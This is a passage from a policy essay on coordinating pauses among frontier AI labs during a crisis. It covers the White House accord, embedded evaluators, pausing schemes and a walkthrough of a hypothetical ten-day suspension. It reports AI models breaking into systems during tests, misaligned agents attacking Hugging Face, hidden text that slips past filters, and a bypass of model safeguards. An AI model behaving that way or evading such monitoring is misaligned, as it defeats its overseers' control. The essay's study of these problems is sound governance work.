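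Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually worries about too much regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller companies fear that customers will prefer models with a government seal of approval. The secrecy also makes coordination harder, because labs that did not take part cannot know what the others agreed to.

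The framework has no published penalty, but companies may not feel entirely free to refuse after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

### Four chiefs in one day

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. As The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) noted, critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the labs could in theory stop themselves.

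The heads of the labs then made the case under their own names. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Washington time on Saturday 12 September. His rivals responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab SpaceXAI, wrote an hour after the essay appeared that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

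All four men could see these public messages, so by the evening it was close to common knowledge that each favoured a slower pace. That is useful because a lab that would slow down if others did previously had to guess what they wanted. But as with promises in the stag hunt, a lab has a reason to endorse a slowdown whether or not it means to take part. None of the three replies included a date, a measurement or a specific activity that the company would stop. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that it was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop".

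### Amodei's plan

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was much more detailed than the replies. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every leading lab to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

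By "pacing" he did not mean stopping. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and a limit on the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
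3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the step on evaluators. The other steps are proposals, and the labs have not publicly agreed on a numerical limit.

According to ABC News, Amodei thought the most feasible agreement with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Governments could use satellites to photograph missile silos, but they have no similarly easy way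 to observe how quickly a lab's models are improving.

The plan also includes a competitor clause. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. The lead sets the maximum slowdown, but nobody can measure it precisely. Two American labs with different estimates would disagree about when the slowdown had to end, and a lab that wanted to end it could choose a low estimate. The uncertain threshold in the climate experiments posed a similar problem.

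In a 2026 Straits Times article, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser objected that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The writer cited research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but acknowledged that it did not cover political leaders. The two governments announced their channel for reporting AI incidents within two weeks of Amodei's essay, so its language did not prevent limited cooperation, though a speed limit would need far more goodwill.

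Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, especially under a plan from the company that was winning. A leader does have more to gain than its rivals from rules that keep everyone in their current position. But a company that is behind can't easily slow an industry down, so a leader's proposal may be the only kind with much chance of working.

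The labs were meanwhile holding less ambitious talks. In mid-September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said his company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays his remarks from a Bloomberg report. He compared the work to airlines' decades of cooperation on safety. The comparison is encouraging, but airlines also have regulators who can ground an aircraft and independent investigators who examine crashes. The three labs have not published any terms for their talks, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them is obliged to warn the others.

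### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI (his lab's older name) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models, followed by two more general points.

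| Part of the accord | What a company should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks; make sure models do not break into systems | Which finding should make a company stop |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How quickly |
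| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Which standard the auditor should apply |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the auditors and the teams, and make sure that problems get fixed | What happens if the committee does nothing |
| Regular meetings | Develop standards and good practices with the other signatories | Whether the companies meet in an emergency |
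| Future law | Carry out the measures whether or not Congress turns them into law | When a law would be needed |

The clause on controls calls for companies to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had done this during tests, so the signatories had a specific, recent problem in mind.

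The accord creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Supporters regard the voluntary approach as a strength. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president welcomed the accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (Bolt, 2026), from a conservative outlet, was similarly favorable. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

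Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Newsweek's commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that morality is a poor way to regulate a potentially devastating technology, and that few people associate morality with corporate boardrooms.

The four layers address some of what went wrong at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks, as Basu notes. A team that checks the controls and reports to independent directors could make such warnings harder to ignore. But each layer operates within one company. The accord does not require a company to warn another, search its records when a rival reports an attack, or stop anything when a rival finds a fault. It also does not cover Chinese labs or American companies that did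 not sign.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and have set dates in January for standards on controls and for reviews by their boards. This is an improvement, because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The order of the dates is slightly awkward, though, because the first AI auditors will start work before the companies have settled their standards. Financial auditors, by comparison, check a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write.

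### Outsiders inside the labs

A promise to pause is more convincing if someone outside the lab can check it, which is the main attraction of embedded evaluators. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. They would check whether a lab follows its own rules, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the lab trains them. Altman called the idea "great" and said OpenAI would do the same.

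Both companies have started. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access. OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

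METR now works inside two rival companies, which could be useful in a crisis. If Labs A and B both had METR staff in their offices, METR could see whether each had stopped its models from writing code and tell the other, without the labs having to show each other anything. The labs would have to agree to this beforehand, because evaluators who write public reports do not automatically have permission to tell a competitor what they saw the same day. A delay of a few weeks, which matters little for an annual report, would make the information useless in a ten-day suspension.

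Embedded evaluators have other limits. They depend on the company for access, and METR acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation that wanting to be invited back had influenced some of its drafting. They can't order anyone to stop. Six people also can't watch everything that thousands of agents do, so they would need to use the company's monitoring systems, which the fault may have disabled. Evaluators at two American labs also can't provide any information about Lab E.

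### Anthropic slows down by itself

On 30 November, Anthropic went further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

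Anthropic also adopted its own speed limit, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. After it finishes a new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the next one. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors did not obviously penalize the company for slowing down, though they may have thought the delay too short to matter, and one morning's trading is weak evidence.

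Anthropic's two-week wait is the nearest real counterpart to the ten-day suspension. Both keep the newest model away from some of the lab's own development work. The wait could even serve as a focal point, since a lab choosing the length of an emergency pause without being able to reach its rivals might settle on two weeks because one of them had already chosen it. But Anthropic's wait begins when a model is finished, whereas Lab A needs the others to respond to a fault, possibly in models they have been using for months.

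The law that Amodei proposes would make Anthropic and its rivals wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic will accept alone. The difference suggests roughly how much less cautious a lab is when it can't count on the others to wait too.

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic even without a law. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This may well work for evaluators or risk reports, which do some good at each lab that adopts them, but it is less promising for a suspension that all five labs must start within hours of one another. Few others have taken up the legal proposals so far. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

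### What the labs would owe in the ten-day suspension

Suppose Labs A to D had all signed the White House Accord, taken part in the framework for access before release, and admitted embedded evaluators. They would have made more promises than most real labs have, and those promises would apply to the hidden instructions roughly as follows.

| Promise | Would the fault set it off? | What would follow? |
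|---|---|---|
| The labs' own safety policies | Perhaps at Lab A, if it judges the risk severe | Lab A strengthens its safeguards; the others owe nothing until they find the fault themselves |
| Access before release | No, since it depends on a planned launch | Lab B's new model, due in two weeks, may already be under review and partly off limits to its staff |
| White House Accord | Yes, at any of the four labs whose controls detect it | Each lab fixes its own systems and tells its board |
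| Embedded evaluators | They might notice it | They report on it, perhaps after redactions |
| US–China incident channel | Possibly, if officials consider it serious enough | Washington warns Beijing |

Lab A needs the other four labs to stop work because of a fault it has found, and none of these promises obliges them to. The accord comes closest, because Lab B has agreed to find and fix problems in its own models. Once Lab A had shown it the evidence, Lab B would find it hard to justify not checking for the fault. But Lab B could search its code while its models kept writing more code, and still claim to have kept its promise.

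The purposes in these texts would not help Lab C much on the fourth day either, when it discovers that the fault also spreads through its test programs. Lab C would know from the accord that it should control its own models, but not whether to sacrifice its tests for the sake of software that all five labs share, or whom to call first.

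## What arrangements could make a shared intent hold in an AI crisis?

On the fourth day of the suspension, Lab C doesn't know whether to give up its test programs or whom to call first. Researchers have proposed several ways for labs and governments to settle such questions before a crisis. Most are still untried in AI, so the evidence comes from other fields, one small pilot study and a few exercises.

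### A registry of emergency plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, a public body that would collect emergency plans in advance. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. For each scenario, labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated "if-then" plan in a standard format, setting out what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans for gaps and conflicts and suggest changes. The participants would then practise together, and the results of drills and real incidents would be added to the library.

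Many labs already publish triggers. Mengesha also wants them to exchange their decision logic, the reasoning that leads from a trigger to an action. Suppose Labs B and D both promise to suspend work if another lab, such as Lab A, reports a serious shared fault. Under Lab B's plan, its head of security decides within 12 hours, but only after reproducing the fault in Lab B's newest model. Under Lab D's plan, its board decides, and it will accept an outside evaluator's word because the lab has few staff who could check. From these plans, Lab A would learn months ahead what it couldn't learn from the triggers alone: that it needs a test Lab B can run without seeing Lab A's models, and that somebody must be able to reach Lab D's board on a Sunday.

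AI incident reporting could borrow from public health and nuclear safety. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators use a common severity scale, so they don't have to argue during an accident about how to describe it. Washington and Beijing have announced neither a reporting deadline nor a common severity scale for their new incident channel.

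As Mengesha acknowledges, vagueness gives labs room to bargain with regulators and rivals. The registry would therefore reward good plans, perhaps with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. A lab might also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger occurred and it failed to act. The bond matters most for a lab that would gain by carrying on alone, but it also gives labs a reason to choose triggers that will hardly ever occur. The reviewers would have to mark such plans down, and the rewards for a good mark would have to be large enough to matter to labs.

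Mengesha lists other ways the registry could fail. The scenarios might be too narrow to include the crisis that arrives, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Participants might mistake filing a plan for being prepared. Companies might file detailed plans that they lack the means or the intention to carry out. Companies could also abuse their influence over the choice of scenarios to leave out threats, and officials could abuse theirs to add threats and gain powers.

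Mengesha's remedy is regular review and exercises. An unannounced drill would probably expose a plan filed for show, because the person named in it would not answer the phone or would not know what to do. It would be worse at exposing a lab that could carry out its plan but did not intend to.

Nobody could force a lab to follow its plan. Mengesha accepts this, but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need practice. The system could start in one country or among a few labs, provided the formats were compatible. This is a good argument for promises that help even if some labs refuse to make them, such as a promise to search records after an attack by an unknown agent. It is weaker for the ten-day suspension, which would achieve little if only four of five labs took part.

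### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published a more specific scheme in 2023, called coordinated pausing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes it as the most developed proposal of its kind. It has five steps:

1. Someone tests the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
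3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds defined beforehand.

The scheme comes in several versions, which differ in what would make a lab pause.

| Version | Why a lab would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each lab decides alone, so none can count on the others |
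| Agreement | A promise to the other labs | The greatest antitrust risk |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor who tests every lab's models and calls the pauses | Easier to defend in court, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| Legal duty | A law requires it | Needs a legislature, and does not bind labs abroad |

Felstead points out a problem with the middle two versions. Commitment, notification, checking and penalties make a pause more likely to work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that competitors had made an agreement. Felstead would prefer a law, since a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring, but he doubts that Congress will pass one soon.

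The third step also leaves open the hard question of which models count as "similar models." After a failed test for skill in designing pathogens, for example, the term might mean models with similar test scores. But in the ten-day suspension, the labs' models are linked by shared software, and a model with quite different abilities could still pass on the hidden text. Labs would need to agree on what makes a model similar for each type of fault.

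Nobody has used the scheme, and appeals made without one have achieved little. In 2023 an open letter asked all labs to stop their largest training runs for six months, and none did. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it warned, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Should AI companies pause frontier AI development* (2026), that training runs are easy to hide and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges.

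Later proposals try to make a pause easier to check. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is for the government to make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors would then have to confirm what the machines were doing, instead of proving that no forbidden research was happening anywhere. Another option would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. That rule would have kept Lab A's newest models away from most of its code, although Lab E's older model shows that older models aren't guaranteed to be safe.

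*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* covers the first weeks of a crisis. It predicts something like the Cuban missile crisis, in which about fifteen people made the main decisions in thirteen days. The president would call in the heads of the American labs to sign a voluntary "Pacing Charter" on what they would not do and how they would check one another. A first deal with China would take two to four weeks and give the two sides about three months to negotiate a better one. To check compliance, governments would use tools they already trust, such as spies, satellites and inspectors, because they would have no time to learn new ones.

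This is realistic about how governments behave in a hurry, but satellites can't detect which model is writing code. Even two weeks of negotiation would outlast the ten-day suspension. For a fault like Lab A's, the parties would need to have made the deal before the fault occurred.

A pause can become harder to sustain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have agreed to pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In one example, cooperation is possible only through month 18.9, a figure that depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast. A ten-day suspension is well inside any such limit, but the labs could not keep renewing it indefinitely with the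 same level of monitoring.

### Agreements that wait for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that a binding global agreement on AI is close to impossible at present. But a crisis might suddenly make governments willing, and they would then have no time to draft one from scratch. The paper therefore recommends drafting agreements now and leaving them dormant. For example, the United States led work on a full draft of an agreement to phase down HFCs, a group of industrial gases, years before there was enough political support to adopt it. Countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016, under the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

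According to Wilkinson and colleagues, a dormant agreement needs three things. The parties must fix its scope, main obligations and technical language in advance. It must be modular, so that they can activate only the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later. The people who carry it out must be ready to use existing means of enforcement, since new ones would take too long to build. Governments can agree on a draft while postponing the most contentious questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each gives up. Crossing a "red line" agreed in advance, such as using AI to design biological weapons, could activate particular parts.

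Postponing the hardest questions makes a draft easier to write, but governments may then have to settle them during the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that whether anyone uses a draft will depend on political will at the time, and they call their approach second-best. They argue that a draft at least lets governments act quickly if the will is there. Kigali only partly supports this argument, since it suggests that a draft can shorten a negotiation, but its negotiators did not have to finish within hours.

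The paper also recommends confidential channels between decision-makers and between technical experts. Experts helped contain the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, partly because they could work together outside normal diplomacy. Through an expert channel, an engineer at Lab A could send a test to an engineer in Beijing, who could run it and see the fault. This would be hard to do over the government hotline. Scientists from the United States and China already meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but participants would need permission from a lab or ministry to send anything useful.

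The other case studies are a reason for caution. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises tend to produce lasting cooperation when the cause is clear and the harm falls on all the major powers alike. COVID-19 had the necessary scale, but governments argued about where it came from and blamed one another. Lab A's fault could easily lead to the same kind of dispute, because it appears in both American and Chinese models and nobody knows who had it first. They recommend joint investigations to establish a shared account of the cause. They also suggest non-binding rules for companies on who does what in a crisis, but admit that the present climate is very unfavourable to such rules.

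### Deciding who leads

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. Officials usually rank risks by likelihood and harm instead, and prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped the British list from 2008 to 2020, and the plans for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

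Their library has just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each scenario, they judged whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether it had a substitute, how much it would help and what harm it might do. They then ranked the capabilities under several rules, such as counting only those that help without serious side effects.

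Two forms of coordination, getting institutions to mobilise and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the outcome decisively. Mobilising institutions met that standard in just 4% of scenarios, while cutting off an AI system already in use met it in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination therefore seems useful in many crises but rarely enough to end one. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could ruin the response.

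These numbers are very tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. The team says it isn't strongly committed to the ranking.

Its practical advice is easy enough to follow anyway. Governments should name a lead institution, and if possible a particular office, for each class of crisis, and should check which contacts they have with labs, suppliers and regulators in allied countries. But in its results, scenarios within a class differed about as much as scenarios in different classes, so a label like "cyber" may be a poor guide to what a crisis requires. In the first hours, officials may not even know which label applies. Lab A's hidden instructions could be a foreign attack, a loss of control or an ordinary bug. It might be better to have one office take the first call whatever the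 problem is, and hand over the lead once someone knows more.

### What happened in the exercises

In June 2024, American officials and companies spent four hours working through a simulated attack involving AI. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), Amazon Web Services and Palantir also took part. One benefit was that the cybersecurity agency CISA learned whom to contact at the companies, and they learned whom to contact in government. Such contacts can matter in a crisis. When an unknown agent broke into Hugging Face two years later, the company had nobody to call.

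Published accounts of more recent exercises mostly describe officials and companies rehearsing separately. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model for anyone to download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

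The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no independent way to test FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They didn't know which public systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. They needed help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

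The research organisation RAND runs a similar American series, which simulates a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading lab and later added signs of foreign interference. The players, like the officials in Lab A's case, could not be sure what kind of crisis they faced.

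*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are also privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable.

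These separate rehearsals don't test the part most likely to fail, which is information sharing between labs and governments. In the European exercise, a fictional developer withheld information that officials needed, but a scriptwriter decided what it would withhold. If real lab staff had taken part, the officials could have learned which records a company's lawyers would release on the first night of a crisis.

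### The ten-day suspension, hour by hour

Suppose that the five labs and their governments combined these ideas a year before the fault appears. Each lab has filed its plan and its decision logic, and posted a bond. A dormant agreement contains the half-page shared intent, a module for searching code and a module for suspending particular uses of models. The four American labs have legal protection for both modules, and the Chinese ministry has approved Lab E's participation in principle. One organisation has embedded evaluators in all four American labs, and a Chinese institute does the same job at Lab E. The evaluators may tell each other, on the same day, only whether a lab has searched and whether it has stopped. These are generous assumptions, since no such arrangement exists.

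| Time since Lab A confirmed the fault | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Evaluators at Lab A record the time |
| By hour 6 | Lab A warns the US agency's duty officer |
| Hour 8 | The labs, the cloud provider, the US agency, the EU AI Office and the Chinese ministry join one call |
| Hours 8 to 30 | Every lab runs Lab A's test on its own models and code |
| Hour 30 | Evaluators report the results; if two or more labs have the fault, the suspension goes ahead unless four of the five labs object |
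| Hour 36 | All five labs stop their newest models from writing code unsupervised |
| Every 12 hours after that | Evaluators report each lab as stopped, not stopped or unclear |
| Hour 252 | Evaluators make a final check of the shared software |
| Hour 276 | The suspension ends, unless all five labs renew it |

**Hour 0.** Lab A could delay everything by not calling the fault "confirmed", so the clock should start with an event that leaves little room for judgment, such as a second engineer reproducing the behaviour. The evaluators could see the reproduction in Lab A's records, and an employee could report it if managers tried to hide it. But the agreement can't help if Lab A honestly fails to understand what it is seeing, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

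**Hours 8 to 30.** Lab B has a launch in two weeks, so it might search carelessly and report that it found nothing. Evaluators could test this by hiding harmless samples in its code beforehand. If they hid ten samples at random and Lab B searched only half the code, its chance of finding all ten would be about one in a thousand. If it searched 80% of the code, it would miss at least one sample about 89% of the time. But the samples would have to resemble the real hidden text, and Lab A's newest models write text that existing filters miss. Even an honest report of a clean search would mean only that Lab B found none of the forms it knew to look for.

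If the ministry suspected a trick, engineers at the Chinese institute could download Lab E's older model and reproduce the weaker form of the fault themselves. They could also look for the hidden text in the shared software, which is public. Neither check would require trusting anyone in America, but they would have to take Lab A's word about its unreleased models unless the lab let them run a limited test.

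If the ministry had not decided by hour 30, the other four labs would not know whether Lab E would join, and that kind of doubt makes a stag hunt fail. The agreement could let them pause for 72 hours and extend the pause only if Lab E joins by then. Each would risk three days of work instead of ten. The ministry might still use the three days to see how much its rivals were willing to lose.

**Hour 36.** A lab could cheat most easily by exploiting the word "unsupervised", letting its models keep writing code while an engineer clicked "approve" on every change. This would be visible in the records, since an engineer who approves 400 changes an hour is not reading them. Lab D might instead pay a contractor to run a model and send back the code. AI Futures Project sees a similar loophole in its own proposals, which is that an outside firm could generate training data for a lab. It suggests banning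 such purchases and enforcing the ban with auditors, interviews with whistleblowers and heavy penalties.

The cloud provider would be of limited help. It could see how much computing Lab D used, but Lab D's customers would still be using its products, so its machines would be busy either way. The evaluators might have reason to ask about a sudden rise.

A lab could also ask for an exception, under a right of appeal like the one from 1918 but with a deadline. If Lab B claimed that stopping would interrupt a hospital's work, the models serving that hospital could keep running for 12 hours while the evaluators checked the claim. Everything else at Lab B would stay stopped, so a false claim would gain it very little.

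**Hour 110.** On the fourth day of the suspension, Lab C discovers that the fault also spreads through its test programs. It now has a purpose to guide it, and its filed plan lists whom to call. But Lab C is behind the others and has the most to gain by saying nothing. If its programs put hidden text back into the shared software, the public record of changes would show which account had added it. If the text stayed in Lab C's private code, only an evaluator or an employee could reveal it. Lab C would be more likely to report the fault if doing so hurt it less. The agreement could protect the bond of any lab that reported a new problem within a day, and the other labs could lend Lab C clean test programs.

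**Hour 180.** Lab D's investors now want it to leave the agreement, which allows this with 24 hours' notice and the loss of the bond. An open departure would be better than a secret one because the other labs would have a day to prepare, but it could still defeat the plan. The labs could reduce the damage by asking the people who maintain the shared software to reject new code from any lab the evaluators had not marked as stopped. Four labs could then protect most of the shared software without the fifth, so the suspension would depend less on its most reluctant member. Lab D might still submit code under other names, and its models might pass on the text by routes nobody had thought of.

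At hour 276, if the shared software is still not clean, all five labs have to agree to continue the pause. The threshold experiments suggest that this will be difficult. If the software is clean, every lab restarts at the same moment so that none gains a head start. But a lab might have spent ten days queuing work for its models and then release a large amount of unchecked code on the first morning. The evaluators could compare that day's output with a normal day's, and the maintainers could hold back anything that had not passed the new search.

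## Would a single authority do better?

Even with a year of preparation, the labs and governments need 36 hours to stop the labs' models under the agreement described above. An official with power over all five labs could stop the models in an afternoon. Many soldiers would conclude that the labs and governments are putting a lot of work into a poor substitute for a commander.

### The case for command

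A crisis forces people to make trade-offs quickly. In the ten-day suspension, somebody has to decide whether clean shared software matters more than Lab B's launch and Lab C's test programs. If no one is in charge, the parties can only bargain over this, and the fault spreads while they do.

Partners also protect their own interests, as BP did when it controlled information about the oil spill. A plan that everyone must accept is likely to require no more than the most reluctant member will give. Eisenhower, who led the Allied forces in western Europe in the Second World War, complained that in earlier alliances unity of command had often been "a pious aspiration thinly disguising the national jealousies" of senior officers.

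Finally, nobody is responsible for the overall result. All five labs could truthfully report that they had cleaned their own code while the shared software still contained hidden text. If one official had been responsible for all of it, the public would know whom to blame.

These premises are largely right, but they show only that coordination among equals has serious weaknesses. The case for command also assumes that some authority could reach every important actor, would know enough to give sensible orders, and would not make worse mistakes than the divided group.

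### Afghanistan after 2006

In *Unity of Command in Afghanistan* (2008), Ian Hope blames divided command for much of what was going wrong in the war. Hope, a Canadian colonel, had led a task force in Kandahar from January to August 2006. Until that year, an American headquarters ran most of the ground war, while a separate NATO force expanded outward from Kabul. Each headquarters considered itself at least equal to the other. NATO took over the south in August 2006 and the east in November, and the American headquarters closed in February 2007.

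NATO's supreme commander in Europe was now responsible for the ground war, but US Central Command kept control of six functions that Hope thinks should have gone with it:

- supplies and medical support for American troops
- training the Afghan army
- coordinating special operations
- air support and surveillance
- work against the drug trade
- relations with Pakistan and other neighbours

NATO contingents had to lobby Washington for Afghan battalions to fight beside them. Special forces worked in the same areas under different orders. They usually coordinated well, but sometimes NATO troops accidentally spoiled a special forces mission or suffered the consequences of one. NATO officers could not work in the centre that allocated aircraft, because it was in Qatar, which had no suitable agreement with NATO. Hope says air support was very reliable, but the allies still suspected that they got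 lower priority.

The study is good evidence that split control causes friction and resentment, but much weaker evidence that it caused the insurgency to grow. Hope relied on interviews and his own experience to keep the paper unclassified, and he admits that this evidence is anecdotal. His most striking evidence is that his task force carried out 27 offensive operations with an average of only 20 Afghan soldiers, and seven with none. But he was then serving under the American-led operation, before NATO took over the south, so the later split cannot explain the low Afghan numbers.

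Hope also mentions other causes. The war in Iraq was already drawing away aircraft and intelligence when the American headquarters ran the ground war. Insurgents attacked from Pakistan, opium harvests reached record levels, and NATO governments had not prepared for heavy fighting and restricted how their troops could be used. In October 2008, the United States put most of its forces in Afghanistan under the general who already led the NATO force, but the Taliban still won in 2021. Too much else changed in those years for this to be a fair test of unity of command, but a more unified command was not enough to win the war.

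### The bank rescues of 2008

The response to the financial crisis is a more successful example of central control. Chatham House describes how central banks and finance ministries lent emergency money, guaranteed banks and bailed some out. They could act quickly because emergency powers let them bypass people who could normally have blocked a decision. They also already had staff, legal powers and data, and they understood how losses spread from bank to bank.

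Critics say the response gave technocrats and financial regulators more control over the global financial system. Poorer countries felt the effects of the crisis but had little say in the rules that followed. Chatham House sees the same danger for AI, and notes that people still dispute how well the rescue worked.

Speed also depended on lawmakers, not just the officials in charge. In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for money to rescue the banks. The House of Representatives rejected the first bill, and Congress passed another a few days later. Worldwide, each government ran its own rescue and coordinated with others through bodies such as the G20, a group of large economies, rather than answering to a single authority.

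### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the US government tried something close to command over an AI company. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it.

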